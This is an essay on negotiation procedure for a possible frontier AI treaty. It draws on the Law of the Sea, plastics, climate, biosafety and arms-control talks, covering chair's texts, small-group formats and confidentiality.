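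In 1978 the conference agreed that nobody could revise the text without widespread and substantial support for the change. It also divided the remaining seabed questions among three negotiating groups, only one of which Engo chaired. Engo had moved the text towards his own bloc's position, which fits Tallberg's theory, but he lost much of his influence once the other side no longer trusted him, which fits the rival theory.

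Most delegates expected to finish in 1981. That March, the new Reagan administration ordered a review of the draft and replaced the senior American negotiators. In 1982 it proposed a long list of amendments on seabed mining. It objected that companies would have to share their technology, that the seabed authority could limit production, and that the United States had no guaranteed seat on the authority's council. It also objected to a clause that let a future conference change the mining rules for every party, including those that voted against the change. According to United Nations records, several delegations proposed that such changes take effect only after all parties had ratified them, but the conference settled for ratification by three quarters.

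On 30 April 1982 the United States asked for a recorded vote, and the conference adopted the convention by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States, Israel, Turkey and Venezuela voted against it, and Britain, West Germany and the Soviet Union were among the abstainers. In December 117 states signed the convention on the day it opened for signature, but the United States did not.

The convention did not get the 60 ratifications it needed until November 1993. Nearly all came from developing countries, which could not finance seabed mining on their own. The UN secretary-general had started informal talks with the industrial states in 1990, and in July 1994 the General Assembly voted 121 to 0, with 7 abstentions, to adopt an agreement that rewrote the mining rules. The agreement removed the production limits and the duty to share technology, cancelled the review clause, and reserved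 a council seat for the United States if it joined. The convention entered into force that November and had 166 parties twenty years later, including the European Union. The US government signed the 1994 agreement, but the Senate has never approved it or the convention.

Edward Miles, cited by Buzan, argued that nobody should try anything similar again. On speed, his view is hard to dispute, since the convention entered into force almost 21 years after the conference's first session. But the single text was not the main cause of the delay. It broke the 1975 deadlock in nineteen days, and the delay after 1982 came mostly from seabed articles that the industrial states would not accept. The rule that protected the package from a biased chair did make it harder to keep the United States in. However, a looser rule might have encouraged other states to withdraw their own concessions, so it isn't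 obvious that the conference should have chosen differently. An AI treaty would face the same problem if a new American president took office during the talks.

### The plastics treaty talks

Negotiators on the UN plastics treaty have also relied on chairs' texts, with much worse results so far. The talks began in 2022 and involve about 185 countries. A majority want binding measures to limit plastic production, while a smaller group of mainly oil-producing states, including Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia, wants to focus on managing waste.

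The first chair's texts in the plastics treaty talks came from Luis Vayas Valdivieso of Ecuador. Eco-Business' *Chair of global plastics treaty talks seeks to hasten consensus* describes how, before the Busan session in late 2024, he was counting the weeks left for meetings. In Busan he persuaded delegations to work from his own shorter paper, and on 1 December, as the session ended, he issued a chair's text. It kept rival options on the hardest subjects, including production, where one option was a global target and another was no article. Governments didn't adopt the text but accepted it as the starting point for their next session, much as the Law of the Sea delegates had done in 1975.

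That session opened in Geneva in August 2025. Within days the draft had grown from 22 pages to 35, and the number of brackets had risen almost fivefold, to nearly 1,500. On 13 August, a day before the scheduled end, Vayas released a much cleaner version. According to Newsday (2025), it contained no limit on production and did not address the chemicals used in plastic products.

Colombia, Panama, the European Union and many others refused to negotiate on that basis because Vayas had deleted the measures they cared about most. The International Union for Conservation of Nature, an observer at the talks, accepted that a chair may propose new text, but its *Global Plastics Treaty talks hit setback* (2025) complained that the draft had turned the basis of the negotiations "upside down" and said any such text had to stay within the mandate. Gulf states were also unhappy, because they thought the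 scope was still too wide. A second version, in the early hours of 15 August, called current production levels unsustainable but still set no limit. States refused to work from that one either, and the session ended without an agreement.

Vayas may have reasoned that under consensus he had to write something the oil producers could accept. If so, he underestimated how readily the majority would use the same veto. The timing also hurt him, because he needed governments to accept his text within about a day and a half, whereas the 1975 text was a draft they could study at home. It isn't clear that any draft would have succeeded. The Law of the Sea package offered almost every country something, while a cap on production offers oil exporters very little. As Tallberg notes, some negotiations fail because no possible agreement is better for every party than having none.

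Vayas resigned in October 2025 after widespread criticism of how the talks were run, according to Seven Seas Media's *Global Plastics Treaty Negotiations Get a New Chair After Months of Deadlock* (2026). The committee then had no chair for 123 days. When it met in February 2026 to replace him, delegates couldn't agree on a candidate, so they held a secret ballot. IISD, which reports on environmental negotiations, counted 155 members voting, so the winner needed 78 votes. Julio Cordano of Chile won with 63%, according to OceanCare's *Plastics Treaty Negotiations* (2026). Governments used this vote to choose who would write the next draft, although they still disagreed about whether they could vote on the treaty itself.

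Cordano has moved more cautiously. In the plan described in IISD's *Plastic Pollution INC Chair Shares Roadmap for Committee’s Work*, he acknowledged that the committee had no single draft to work on and proposed to review every part of the treaty before writing one. In August 2026, after heads of delegation met in Nairobi that summer, he published an "Aid to Negotiations". According to Blick's *Le futur traité sur le plastique indigne les scientifiques*, he described it in his covering note as an informal reference document that nobody had negotiated or agreed.

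Observers still argued over the paper's content despite the disclaimer. Richard Thompson, a marine biologist who observes the talks, told AFP that the paper resembled the draft that states had rejected in 2025 and was perhaps slightly weaker. The sentence calling current production unsustainable, which had been in the last Geneva draft, was now in brackets. In Packaging Insights' *New UN Global Plastics Treaty document omits accountability mechanisms, NGO warns*, a campaigner treats the brackets as a sign that the sentence will be removed. The campaigner may be right, though brackets normally mean only that somebody objects. Cordano replied that it was not for him to comment on specific elements of the text, according to Packaging Insights' *UN Global Plastics Treaty*. This is a proper answer from a chair, but it understates his influence because he had decided where the brackets went.

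Delegation heads met again in Bangkok in late September, and Cordano afterwards thought a deal was possible in March 2027 (CNA, *Plastic treaty talks chair sees deal possible in March*, 2026). By 2 December he had issued a revised draft. Ocean Conservancy expects the Nairobi session in March to use this draft, which it condemns for abandoning plastics reduction (*A Gut Punch*). Another critic said it "reads like a wishlist from the US and Saudis" (SEJ, *New Plastics Treaty Doc 'Reads Like A Wishlist For US And Saudis'*, 2026). These complaints come mostly from people who want a stronger treaty, and a draft that satisfied them would probably lose the oil producers' support.

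Cordano has at least given governments several months to react, and delegation heads are due to meet again in January. The danger is that his informal paper becomes the basis for the treaty because there is no other, without governments ever deciding to use it. Those that dislike it could then reject it in Nairobi on procedural grounds.

### A clause on training runs, before and after

This example is invented, and its positions are guesses at what each side might want. Suppose a rolling text for a frontier AI treaty contains this clause, with three sets of brackets.

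> Each party shall notify the other parties [at least 30 days before] [within 14 days after] the start of any training run expected to use more than [10²⁵] [10²⁶] FLOP. The notice shall state [the developer, the site and the planned compute] [only that a run is taking place].

The United States and China both want to give notice late and reveal little, to protect their companies' plans. Smaller states want early notice and full details. China prefers a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP because fewer of its developers would reach it, while the United States wants 10²⁵ so that the duty doesn't fall mainly on American companies.

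After private consultations, the chair proposes a clean version.

> Each party shall notify the treaty secretariat at least seven days before the start of any training run expected to use more than 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The notice shall state the developer and the planned compute. The secretariat shall pass it to all parties at once.

| Point | What the United States and China gave up | What smaller states gave up |
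|---|---|---|
| Timing | Both must give notice before a run starts | They get seven days' notice instead of 30 |
| Threshold | The United States loses notice of runs between 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and China must report those between 3 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ | Nothing, as they had no firm position |
| Content | Both must name the developer and state the size of the run | They don't learn where it takes place |

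The chair was right to insist on advance notice. At the chip speed assumed for MIRI's limits, 100,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in less than two weeks, so a notice sent 14 days after the start might arrive after the run had ended. Real training runs use chips less efficiently, but a developer could use more chips.

The threshold is more questionable because 3 × 10²⁵ is about halfway between the two demands on a logarithmic scale. If governments expect a chair to choose the midpoint, they will exaggerate their demands. China could have moved the midpoint to 10²⁶, the threshold it wanted, by opening at 10²⁷. A chair should therefore rely on what delegations say in private about their limits, and on technical advice about which training runs are dangerous.

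The compromise also made the clause harder to verify. Inspectors can't match a notice to a data centre if the notice omits the site, and no delegation in the room was mainly concerned with verification. The chair could fix this by having governments give the location to inspectors alone. The word "run" also needs a definition, or a developer could split 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training in half and report neither half.

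### How drafting fails, and the early signs

Drafting can go wrong in at least six ways, most of which give some warning.

- The rolling text grows faster than delegations can settle it. The sign is a draft with more brackets at the end of a week than at the beginning, as in Geneva in 2025.
- The chair issues a text without clear permission, or too late. Delegations start asking what status it has, or say that they have had no time to consult their capitals.
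- The chair removes something that a large group considers essential. Several blocs reject the text within hours, and whole subjects from the mandate no longer appear in it.
- The chair favours one side. Articles change between versions although nobody proposed the change in an open meeting, as happened with the seabed text in 1977.
- Clean wording hides a dispute. Two governments praise the same sentence and then explain it to journalists in incompatible ways.
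- A government whose participation the treaty needs loses interest in the draft. It may announce a review, replace its senior negotiators, or stop proposing amendments. Silence is easy to mistake for acceptance, so the chair should ask such a government directly which articles it could not ratify.

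## Running small groups inside a plenary conference

Delegations can't settle a draft treaty line by line in plenary. If each of 193 states spoke for three minutes on a single article, one round of statements would take almost ten hours. Conferences therefore do most of their bargaining in smaller meetings, usually of 20 to 60 negotiators, according to Monheim's *The management of multilateral negotiations* (2015). Unlike a core group that writes a text in advance, these groups work while every other delegation is in the building, and their text needs the plenary's approval.

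### Five working forms

| Form | Who convenes it | Who may enter | How it reports back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact group | The plenary or its chair, to work on one topic | Any delegation | Its facilitator brings agreed text and open points to the plenary |
| Chair's small group | The chair | Delegations the chair invites, often 20 to 30 | The chair presents the result |
| Green Room | The head of the World Trade Organization (WTO), or the minister chairing a WTO conference | Invited heads of delegation, usually 20 to 40 | The convener informs all members, who must still agree by consensus |
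| Vienna setting | The chair | All governments may attend, but only the blocs' spokespersons speak | Other delegations hear the discussion directly |
| Indaba | The conference president | Ministers or heads of delegation, with every bloc represented | The president issues a new draft to everyone |

Contact groups are the most open of these, but openness favours large delegations. If six groups meet at once, a delegation of three people can follow only half of them, while the United States can send specialists to all six. A contact group on an important topic can also become so crowded that nobody will make an offer in it.

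The bargaining then tends to move to a chair's small group, which diplomats also call "friends of the chair". The chair can bring together exactly the delegations that disagree, at an hour's notice. But the delegations left out learn only what the chair tells them, and if they never accepted the group, they may reject its text whatever it contains.

The WTO's small-group meetings are known as Green Room meetings, after the colour of the director-general's conference room in Geneva. At the Seattle trade conference in 1999, the American chair, Charlene Barshefsky, told ministers that she might use a more exclusive process if the open working groups failed. African ministers, most of whom had no place in the Green Room meetings, announced that they could not join a consensus, and the conference ended without a declaration. Another problem was that the United States and the European Union were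 far apart on agriculture. In July 2008, some 30 ministers, and then a group of seven, spent nine days negotiating a later trade round. They failed largely because the United States and India disagreed about protecting farmers from import surges, a dispute that no change in procedure could have resolved.

In an indaba, named after a Zulu word for a gathering of leaders, delegates say what they cannot accept and must also suggest something that might satisfy the other side. South Africa introduced indabas to the climate talks at Durban in 2011. The French hosts held them on the last few nights of the 2015 Paris climate conference. When delegations disagreed about a phrase, the president could send them off to find common wording and report back the same night.

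### The Vienna setting and the Cartagena Protocol

The Vienna setting came out of failed talks in Cartagena, Colombia, in February 1999. The talks were on the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, which regulates the movement of genetically modified organisms between countries. Six crop exporters known as the Miami Group (the United States, Canada, Australia, Argentina, Chile and Uruguay) wanted few restrictions on trade, while most developing countries wanted the right to refuse imports.

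Chee's *The 'Cartagena/Vienna setting'* describes how the chair, the Colombian environment minister Juan Mayr, changed the meetings. Chee took part as a campaigner and sympathised with the developing countries, so her praise for the method should be discounted somewhat, but her account of the mechanics is detailed. More than 100 developing countries had agreed to speak through one person, which gave them no more voice than the six exporters in the Miami Group. In a small group at Cartagena, Mayr gave the developing countries four speakers and the Miami Group two. The European Union, the Central American and Caribbean states, the Central and Eastern European states and a "Compromise Group" started by Norway and Switzerland had one each. Each speaker could bring two advisers, so the room held about 30 negotiators.

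This didn't save the Cartagena session, and delegates agreed afterwards to open later contact groups to all governments. In July 1999 Mayr met the blocs' spokespersons in Montreal and promised to send every government the minutes and correspondence from his consultations. According to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Chairman's Summary* (1999), all the spokespersons expressed a clear commitment to having a protocol. This is Mayr's own account, but it suggests he checked for political will before designing the next meeting.

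That meeting took place in Vienna from 15 to 19 September. The blocs first met separately for two days, which helped the developing countries most because they had few other chances to meet. On the third day the blocs talked to each other, and Mayr chaired the last two days. Delegates sat with their bloc instead of in alphabetical order, with advisers behind the spokespersons. The spokespersons drew coloured balls from a bag to set the speaking order, and Mayr questioned anyone whose position was unclear. He kept the discussion to concepts and possible solutions and left the wording for later.

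In Montreal in January 2000, delegates combined the Vienna setting with ordinary contact groups. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin, the opening day began with a short plenary, the blocs' spokespersons then discussed the contact groups' work, and the contact groups on commodities and scope met in the afternoon and evening. The meeting drew 133 governments, and delegates adopted the protocol early on 29 January after nine days of talks, according to the Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–28 January 2000* (2000). The protocol entered into force in September 2003.

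The politics had also changed, as European shoppers had turned against genetically modified food and the collapse in Seattle eight weeks earlier had made another public failure unattractive. Chee credits public pressure with the final success and thinks the procedure made that success much easier. The outcome disappointed many of the states that had gained a fairer hearing. SUNS (2000), a trade news bulletin, reported that most countries had mixed feelings, partly because the protocol did not override WTO rules.

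The United States, Canada, Australia and Argentina never joined the biosafety protocol. It still affects them somewhat, because an importing country can apply its rules to any shipment at its border. Border checks would not protect members of an AI treaty in the same way, since a dangerous model trained in one country can harm others without passing through customs. Adopting a treaty despite the main producers' doubts would therefore be worth less for AI than it was for biosafety.

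The meetings had practical faults too. The contact groups had no interpreters, so delegates who did not speak English had to negotiate over an English text. The developing countries' bloc had to meet in a large hall without microphones, and its members sometimes shouted to be heard. An AI conference would need to fund interpreters and adequate meeting rooms so that everyone could be heard.

### Copenhagen, Cancún and Paris

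Three major UN climate conferences in six years allow a closer comparison, because they took place under the same convention, had almost the same members and all relied on consensus.

| | Copenhagen, 2009 | Cancún, 2010 | Paris, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host's early drafting | A private draft that leaked | A promise that there was "no Mexican text" | Frequent drafts based on consultations |
| Decisive meetings | About 28 countries, then five | Open consultations led by pairs of ministers | Indabas and meetings with every delegation |
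| National leaders | Arrived at the end | Mostly stayed away | Came at the start, then left |
| US-China position | A deal on the last day | The Copenhagen deal still stood | A joint announcement 13 months earlier |
| Emissions cuts | Governments fought over how to divide them | Governments built on existing pledges | Each country set its own target |
| Result | The plenary took note | Adopted over Bolivia's objection | Adopted by consensus |

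In Copenhagen, the Danish hosts had privately prepared a compromise draft. *The Guardian* published it on the second day, and developing countries objected to its contents and to the hosts having written it. Denmark's climate minister and its prime minister's office had also been feuding, and the minister's chief adviser had resigned a few weeks before the conference. The prime minister, Lars Løkke Rasmussen, took over as conference president when the leaders arrived. Nearly all of Monheim's interviewees complained that he had little experience of such negotiations.

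Rasmussen brought together about 28 countries, according to Tørstad's *How France Delivered COP21* (2026). Monheim puts the group at 30 leaders, with some 90 other heads of state and government left out. Stevenson and Dryzek's *Enhancing the Legitimacy of Multilateral Climate Governance* reports that many states and campaigners denounced the group as unrepresentative. This criticism was only partly fair. According to openDemocracy's *From Copenhagen to Flopenhagen through Hopenhagen*, the group included small island states and some of the most vulnerable countries. The larger problem was that the other states had not agreed to let this group write the final text.

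The United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa then settled the last terms among themselves. Monheim reports that they argued constructively and reached a compromise on the main issues, so the small meeting worked as a place to bargain. The process failed at the next step, when other delegations had only an hour to consider the result. Bolivia, Cuba, Nicaragua, Sudan, Tuvalu and Venezuela were among those that objected. Rasmussen called for a vote and admitted to the plenary that he did not know "your rules". The plenary took note of the accord but did not adopt it.

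Mexico ran the next conference differently. Its foreign minister, Patricia Espinosa, had consulted widely during the year, including with the Latin American governments that had led the opposition in Copenhagen. In Cancún, delegations could join the informal meetings on the main disputes whenever they wished. Espinosa issued a compromise text on the last day, despite assurances that there was no Mexican text, and delegates gave her a standing ovation. When Bolivia alone refused to accept it, she ruled that a consensus existed, which Monheim calls a borderline decision.

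Comparing these two conferences gives the best evidence that procedure matters. The largest powers supported the compromise both times, and Monheim found that countries' interests had hardly changed in the year between. The substance was similar too, since the Cancún Agreements adopted the Copenhagen Accord's 2°C goal and built on its national pledges and funding promises. Yet Cuba, Nicaragua and Venezuela, which had objected in Copenhagen, let the Cancún text pass.

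But the negotiators at Cancún also had an easier job. Leaders had already made the hardest bargain in Copenhagen, and governments put off deciding whether their next agreement would be legally binding. Smaller states also feared that a second failure would move climate diplomacy into meetings of powerful countries. Better management probably explains why the plenary accepted the text, but it had much less effect on what the text required.

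The French hosts of the Paris conference studied Copenhagen for years. Tørstad describes short meetings with every delegation at which French officials mostly listened, while regional experts tracked what each country could accept. Informal groups had one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country, and the blocs chose their own representatives. New drafts came out each morning. The French gave drafting tasks to delegations that had obstructed earlier talks, so that they would recognise their own words in the final text.

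Tørstad blames the failure in Copenhagen on procedure rather than substance, which seems too simple. Before the Paris conference, Presidents Obama and Xi had announced their climate goals together, and more than 180 countries had prepared national pledges. The Paris Agreement let each government choose its own target, so negotiators no longer had to divide up emissions cuts, which they had failed to do in Copenhagen. Tørstad also advises future hosts to bring the most powerful delegations into line before the conference, which is hard to reconcile with a purely procedural explanation.

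Procedure did help on the last afternoon in Paris. American officials noticed that the final draft said developed countries "shall" set economy-wide targets for cutting emissions, where they had expected "should". With the stronger word, the agreement might have needed the consent of the US Senate. After hurried private talks, a secretariat official read out the change in a list of minor corrections, and the conference president, Laurent Fabius, declared the agreement adopted. Nicaragua raised its complaints only afterwards. Delegates probably wouldn't have let this pass in Copenhagen, where they distrusted their hosts.

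### Research on fair procedure

Monheim's *The 'power of process'* (2013) compares three failed conferences with the successful ones that followed them: the Copenhagen climate conference with Cancún, Seattle with the Doha trade conference of 2001, and Cartagena with Montreal. It draws on 62 interviews with negotiators, UN officials and observers, and on attendance at climate and trade summits between 2010 and 2012. Monheim concluded that organisers strongly influence whether a conference reaches agreement. The later paper covers only the two climate conferences and uses 55 interviews. All the interviewees thought the Copenhagen process lacked transparency and 97% found it exclusive, while 76% called Cancún transparent and 87% called it inclusive.

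These numbers show that negotiators remembered the two conferences very differently, but the interviewees already knew which one had failed, and people tend to remember a failed meeting as badly run. In all three of Monheim's pairs, the better-managed conference also came second, so it could build on the first one's drafts and mistakes. The Doha conference opened two months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when many governments wanted to show unity. A well-run first attempt that failed would have been a useful check, but the study's design doesn't allow for one.

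Monheim also has a professional interest in the conclusion. Monheim and Walker, in *Paving the Way for Consensus*, list the French, Moroccan, Fijian and British presidencies of the climate talks among their centre's clients. In April 2014, Monheim briefed the French team on the lessons of Copenhagen, according to the Grantham Research Institute's *Grantham associate's work on negotiation management recognised in French government study*. French praise for the method therefore isn't fully independent support for the findings, though this doesn't make them wrong.

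Statistical studies can avoid relying on negotiators' memories. In *Procedures matter*, Albin and Druckman found a strong relationship between trade negotiators' respect for principles of justice and the effectiveness of their agreements, in both bilateral and multilateral talks. They later applied the same method to 20 environmental negotiations that ended between 1911 and 2009. Two coders read accounts of each case and rated the influence of four principles of fair procedure: fair representation, fair treatment, voluntary agreement and transparency. The coders also scored the result on five measures, including the number of issues settled, the support among the parties and the time it took.

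In the ten environmental negotiations with 20 or more parties, fair procedure and effectiveness had a correlation of 0.81, where 1 is a perfect match. With only ten cases, a standard calculation gives a plausible range of about 0.37 to 0.95 for the true figure. Of the four principles of fair procedure, fair representation had the strongest link to effectiveness, at 0.79, and it mattered more than transparency. Fairer procedures were more clearly associated with better agreements than with faster ones. The coders did not know what the researchers expected to find, but they scored both the procedure and the result, so knowing that a conference had failed could have made them judge its procedure more harshly.

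By contrast, fair procedure had no significant link with effectiveness in the ten smaller environmental negotiations, most of which were bilateral. The link turned negative once the researchers allowed for how fairly the parties proposed to share costs and benefits. The researchers suggest that equal treatment may hinder negotiations when the parties have very unequal power. Yet their studies of bilateral trade and arms control talks found a positive link. The evidence therefore gives little guidance on talks between the United States and China alone but is more useful for a large conference.

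People outside the conference also judge its procedure. For *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations* (2019), Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg surveyed about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States in autumn 2016. They randomly assigned some people to read a sentence crediting an international organisation with a good quality, such as holding its meetings about military conflicts in public, and then rate their confidence in it from 0 to 10. A control group rated the organisation without reading such a sentence.

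| Quality in the sentence | Average rise in confidence |
|---|---|
| Good effects on democracy within countries | 0.53 |
| Efficient decisions | 0.46 |
| Open decision-making | 0.43 |
| Equal sharing of benefits | 0.38 |
| Effective problem-solving | 0.37 |
| Equal say for members | 0.26 |

All six effects were statistically significant when Dellmuth and colleagues combined the answers on three subjects. When they analysed each subject separately, five of the six sentences raised confidence in the International Monetary Fund, but only the two about democratic qualities did so for the UN's work on security, and none did for its work on climate change. The survey took place less than a year after the Paris Agreement, which Dellmuth and colleagues suggest may have made people's views on climate harder to shift.

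Efficiency raised confidence about as much as openness did, so the chair of an AI conference who moves some bargaining into a small group might lose some public confidence through secrecy and gain some through speed. The experiment can't show which effect would be larger, because each sentence described only one quality, and all of them were about established organisations. Delegates, rather than ordinary citizens, also decide whether to block a text in plenary, and Albin and Druckman's results on representation are more relevant to them.

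### Rules for an AI conference

Suppose the United States and China have accepted most of a draft treaty, and about 190 other states are attending the conference. The conference's rules might include the following.

The chair may convene a small group of 16 speakers, each with two advisers. The United States and China have one seat each. States that supply advanced chips or the machines to make them choose two speakers, states that host large data centres choose two, and other states with developers of advanced models choose two. The remaining states choose eight, by region. The chair publishes the criteria and the list of members at least a day before the group meets. The group reports to the plenary at 1 p.m. and 7 p.m. each day. It may propose text but may not finalise it. The plenary decides only on text that all delegations have had for at least 24 hours in all six UN languages.

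The group would have 48 people in the room, within the usual range Monheim gives. The rules follow fairly directly from the lessons of Copenhagen and Cancún, but a sensible chair could object to each rule.

Published criteria might start a new dispute. Delegations could spend the first week arguing over how many chips make a data centre large. Taiwan would also fit the category of chip suppliers better than any state in it, but most governments do not recognise it as a state. The chair would lose some freedom to bring in a difficult government whose objection might block the text. Letting the chair invite two extra delegations for a particular topic, and announce their names at the next report, would restore part of that freedom. Delegations would still argue over definitions, but it is better that they do so in the first week than after the group has written a compromise.

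There are hardly any blocs on AI, which makes representation by bloc difficult. The Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries, usually negotiates together with China and includes both Gulf states with enormous data centres and countries with unreliable electricity. A spokesperson for such a varied group could say little beyond the few sentences its members had agreed on. The sample rules therefore group some states by their role in AI, much as the biosafety negotiators grouped themselves by their trade interests. Chee reports that the Compromise Group in Montreal did not require its members to agree with each other, so Norway and Mexico could take their own positions. Speakers for AI blocs should likewise be free to report that their members disagree.

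Fixed reports to the plenary could make negotiators less candid. If an American delegate hinted that Washington might accept earlier notice of training runs, the group would not want the whole plenary to hear it soon afterward. Delegates might then make their real offers outside the conference. The chair could limit each report to the articles under discussion, the options still open and the time of the next meeting, without saying who had offered what. Other delegations would then know less than they would like. Albin and Druckman's finding that representation mattered more than transparency suggests that, if the chair has to relax one of these rules, it should be the reporting rule.

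The rule against finalizing text outside the plenary carries the greatest risk. If the United States and China reach a finely balanced bargain on inspections and the plenary reopens one half of it, they could sign the original text bilaterally and leave everyone else out. Even without amendments, a 24-hour delay gives opponents at home time to pressure a government that has just made a concession. The plenary could lower the risk by considering only amendments with broad support across several blocs, under a rule similar to the one the Law of the Sea conference adopted in 1978.

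The plenary could still refuse a text that the two largest powers had accepted, but it could seldom rewrite one without losing their support. Smaller states would therefore have to win most of their changes earlier, through the eight regional seats. A regional speaker who needed a day to consult thirty governments would often respond too late, so each bloc should decide before the conference which points its speaker may settle alone.

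## Deciding what stays confidential and who may observe

Governments negotiating a treaty must decide how much to disclose about each draft, offer and private meeting. For example, if a chair's small group reports to the plenary twice a day, somebody has to decide what to omit from its reports. Governments must also decide whether AI companies, campaigners and journalists may attend, and what these observers may read.

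### Bargaining with and without an audience

Confidentiality lets a negotiator withdraw an offer if the other side refuses it. If the offer were public, it would become the starting point for the next round, so a careful negotiator would not make it.

The political scientist David Stasavage modelled the drawbacks of both open and closed negotiations in *Open-Door or Closed-Door?* (2004). In his model, a representative bargains for a public that can't tell whether the representative shares its aims. If the public can watch, the representative has a reason to demand more than is sensible in order to look loyal. Stasavage calls this posturing, and it makes talks more likely to break down. Behind closed doors, the public sees only the result, which lets a loyal representative compromise but also lets a disloyal one serve someone else's interests.

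Some invented numbers show how these effects compare. Suppose a moderate demand would produce a treaty worth 6 points to the public and has a 90% chance of acceptance, while a tough demand would produce one worth 8 points but has only a 50% chance. The moderate demand yields 5.4 points on average and the tough one 4, so a loyal negotiator would choose the moderate demand in private. But if making the moderate demand in public damages the negotiator's reputation by the equivalent of 2 points, the negotiator does better with the tough demand, by 4 points to 3.4. The public then loses 1.4 points on average.

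Now suppose there is a probability *p* that the negotiator secretly favours AI companies. Such a negotiator would have to copy the loyal one in public but would accept a weak treaty, worth only 2 points, in private. Closed talks are then worth 5.4 − 3.4*p* to the public, compared with 4 for open talks, so they are better as long as *p* is below about 41%. The exact figure is not meaningful, but secrecy is clearly safer when the public has some other check on its negotiators, such as a list of the companies they have met.

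Economists have reached similar results from other starting points, though not always. In the model of *Open Covenants, Privately Arrived At*, negotiators want to seem skilled rather than loyal, and open talks lead the less skilled ones to bargain more aggressively. *Open- versus closed-door negotiations* describes a case in which openness helps, because constituents who can watch the talks can also end them after the other side rejects an offer, which makes the other side less likely to reject one. The US Senate has a similar power, since it can make clear during the talks that it will not approve a treaty.

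Secrecy can also harm governments that are not part of the talks. *Measuring the Cost of Privacy* argues that private settlements of disputes at the World Trade Organization let two states strike deals at the expense of others. The United States and China could do the same by agreeing on chip inspections that fall mainly on Taiwanese and Dutch companies.

When formal meetings become public, negotiators have an incentive to move sensitive discussions to informal settings, according to *Negotiating with your mouth full*, a study of EU Council negotiations from 1990 to 2019. A rule that opens the plenary therefore also needs rules for discussions outside it.

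### Two secret channels that led to agreements

The official US-Soviet talks on limiting nuclear arms opened in Helsinki in November 1969, with Gerard Smith leading the American delegation. They stalled because the Soviet Union wanted to limit only defensive missile systems at first, while the United States also wanted limits on offensive missiles. In early 1971, President Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, took up the problem privately with the Soviet ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin. On 20 May the two governments announced that they would work on a treaty limiting missile defences and agree on some offensive limits at the same time. Smith, who had been negotiating in Vienna that spring, learned of the bargain the day before the announcement.

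The private channel broke the deadlock, and Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed two agreements in Moscow a year later. But Kissinger had left it unclear whether the offensive limits would cover missiles on submarines, and American officials spent much of the following year trying to include them. The final ceilings on these missiles were 950 for the Soviet Union and 710 for the United States. Smith later argued that his delegation's experts would have avoided the mistake. Congress approved the offensive agreement only with Senator Henry Jackson's amendment requesting equal levels in any future treaty.

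The second channel ran through Oman, where American officials secretly met Iranians in Muscat in July 2012 while formal talks between Iran and six powers were making little progress. In March 2013 William Burns, the deputy secretary of state, led a larger team there that included nuclear specialists. The Americans indicated that they might accept some uranium enrichment in Iran under strict limits. Saying so publicly would have provoked an outcry in Congress and in Israel before Iran had offered anything in return. After Hassan Rouhani became Iran's president that August, the two sides drafted much of an interim agreement.

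The United States did not tell its partners in the formal talks about the channel until that autumn. When the six powers met Iran in Geneva in early November 2013, the French foreign minister, Laurent Fabius, objected publicly to the draft, particularly its terms on a reactor at Arak. Negotiators tightened the wording and concluded the interim agreement on 24 November. The full nuclear agreement followed in July 2015.

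The immediate effect of surprising France was a delay of only about two weeks. Israel's government and many members of Congress remained hostile, and President Trump withdrew from the agreement in 2018. Secrecy probably added to their distrust, but they also objected to the terms and would have opposed them even if the talks had been open.

For AI, these cases suggest that a private US-China channel should include technical experts and pass its text to a wider negotiation while the other parties can still change it. Negotiators also need to keep legislators informed. In 1985 the US Senate set up an Arms Control Observer Group, whose members visited the talks in Geneva and received confidential briefings. The Senate approved the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles by 93 votes to 5. The treaty was popular anyway, but no senator in the group could complain of not having been informed.

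### The trade treaty that Europe rejected

Secrecy did far more damage to the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement, a treaty meant to strengthen enforcement of trademarks and copyright. The United States, Japan, the European Union and eight other governments negotiated it from 2008 to 2010. They published no draft for almost two years, although some companies and interest groups in Washington could read parts of the text if they signed secrecy agreements. Everybody else relied on leaks, the first of which appeared in May 2008.

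Leaked papers from the negotiations on the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement suggested that internet providers might have to cut off customers who repeatedly shared copyrighted files. In March 2010 the European Parliament voted 633 to 13 to demand more openness, and the negotiators released an official draft the following month. The final text contained no duty to cut anyone off, but many people still believed it did. The EU signed in January 2012. Large protests followed in Poland and elsewhere, and the member of the Parliament responsible for examining the agreement resigned from that role in protest at the process. On 4 July 2012 the Parliament rejected the agreement by 478 votes to 39, with 165 abstentions. Only Japan ratified it, and it never entered into force.

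The protesters also objected to the text itself, which was vague about what internet companies would have to do. Proposed American laws against online piracy had just caused an uproar too. But secrecy made it harder for supporters to respond when leaked drafts alarmed people, because they could not show what the current draft contained.

People also expected the anti-counterfeiting agreement to affect what they did online every day, but few expected that of an arms treaty. A frontier AI treaty could resemble either one. Notices between governments about large training runs would hardly affect the public, but limits on open models would affect thousands of developers and researchers who had never been consulted.

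### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The closest precedent within AI is the convention mentioned at the start, which the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, negotiated from 2022 to 2024. Preparation was unusually open, with a preliminary committee bringing together governments, companies, academics and campaigners from 2019 to 2021. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) reports that the committee's public consultation drew 260 responses and that its final paper set out most of what later became the treaty.

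A new Committee on Artificial Intelligence held its first plenary in April 2022 and received a mandate to negotiate in June. Serious bargaining did not begin until spring 2023, partly because the European Commission slowed the talks until EU governments had given it negotiating instructions. Before then, in September 2022, the committee created a drafting group open only to potential parties to the treaty. This admitted the United States, Canada and Japan, which were not members of the organisation, and excluded the campaign groups that had taken part since 2019.

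Several of these groups wrote to the committee's chair, the Swiss diplomat Thomas Schneider, asking for seats or at least permission to watch. At the January 2023 plenary, four member states supported closer observation. According to the Council of Europe's official report, *3rd Plenary Meeting* (2023), Schneider replied that openness did not require admitting everyone to every discussion. He promised a plenary before and after each drafting session. Within a few days of a session, all participants would receive the new text with reasons for the changes and could propose amendments. The committee kept the drafting group closed on those terms.

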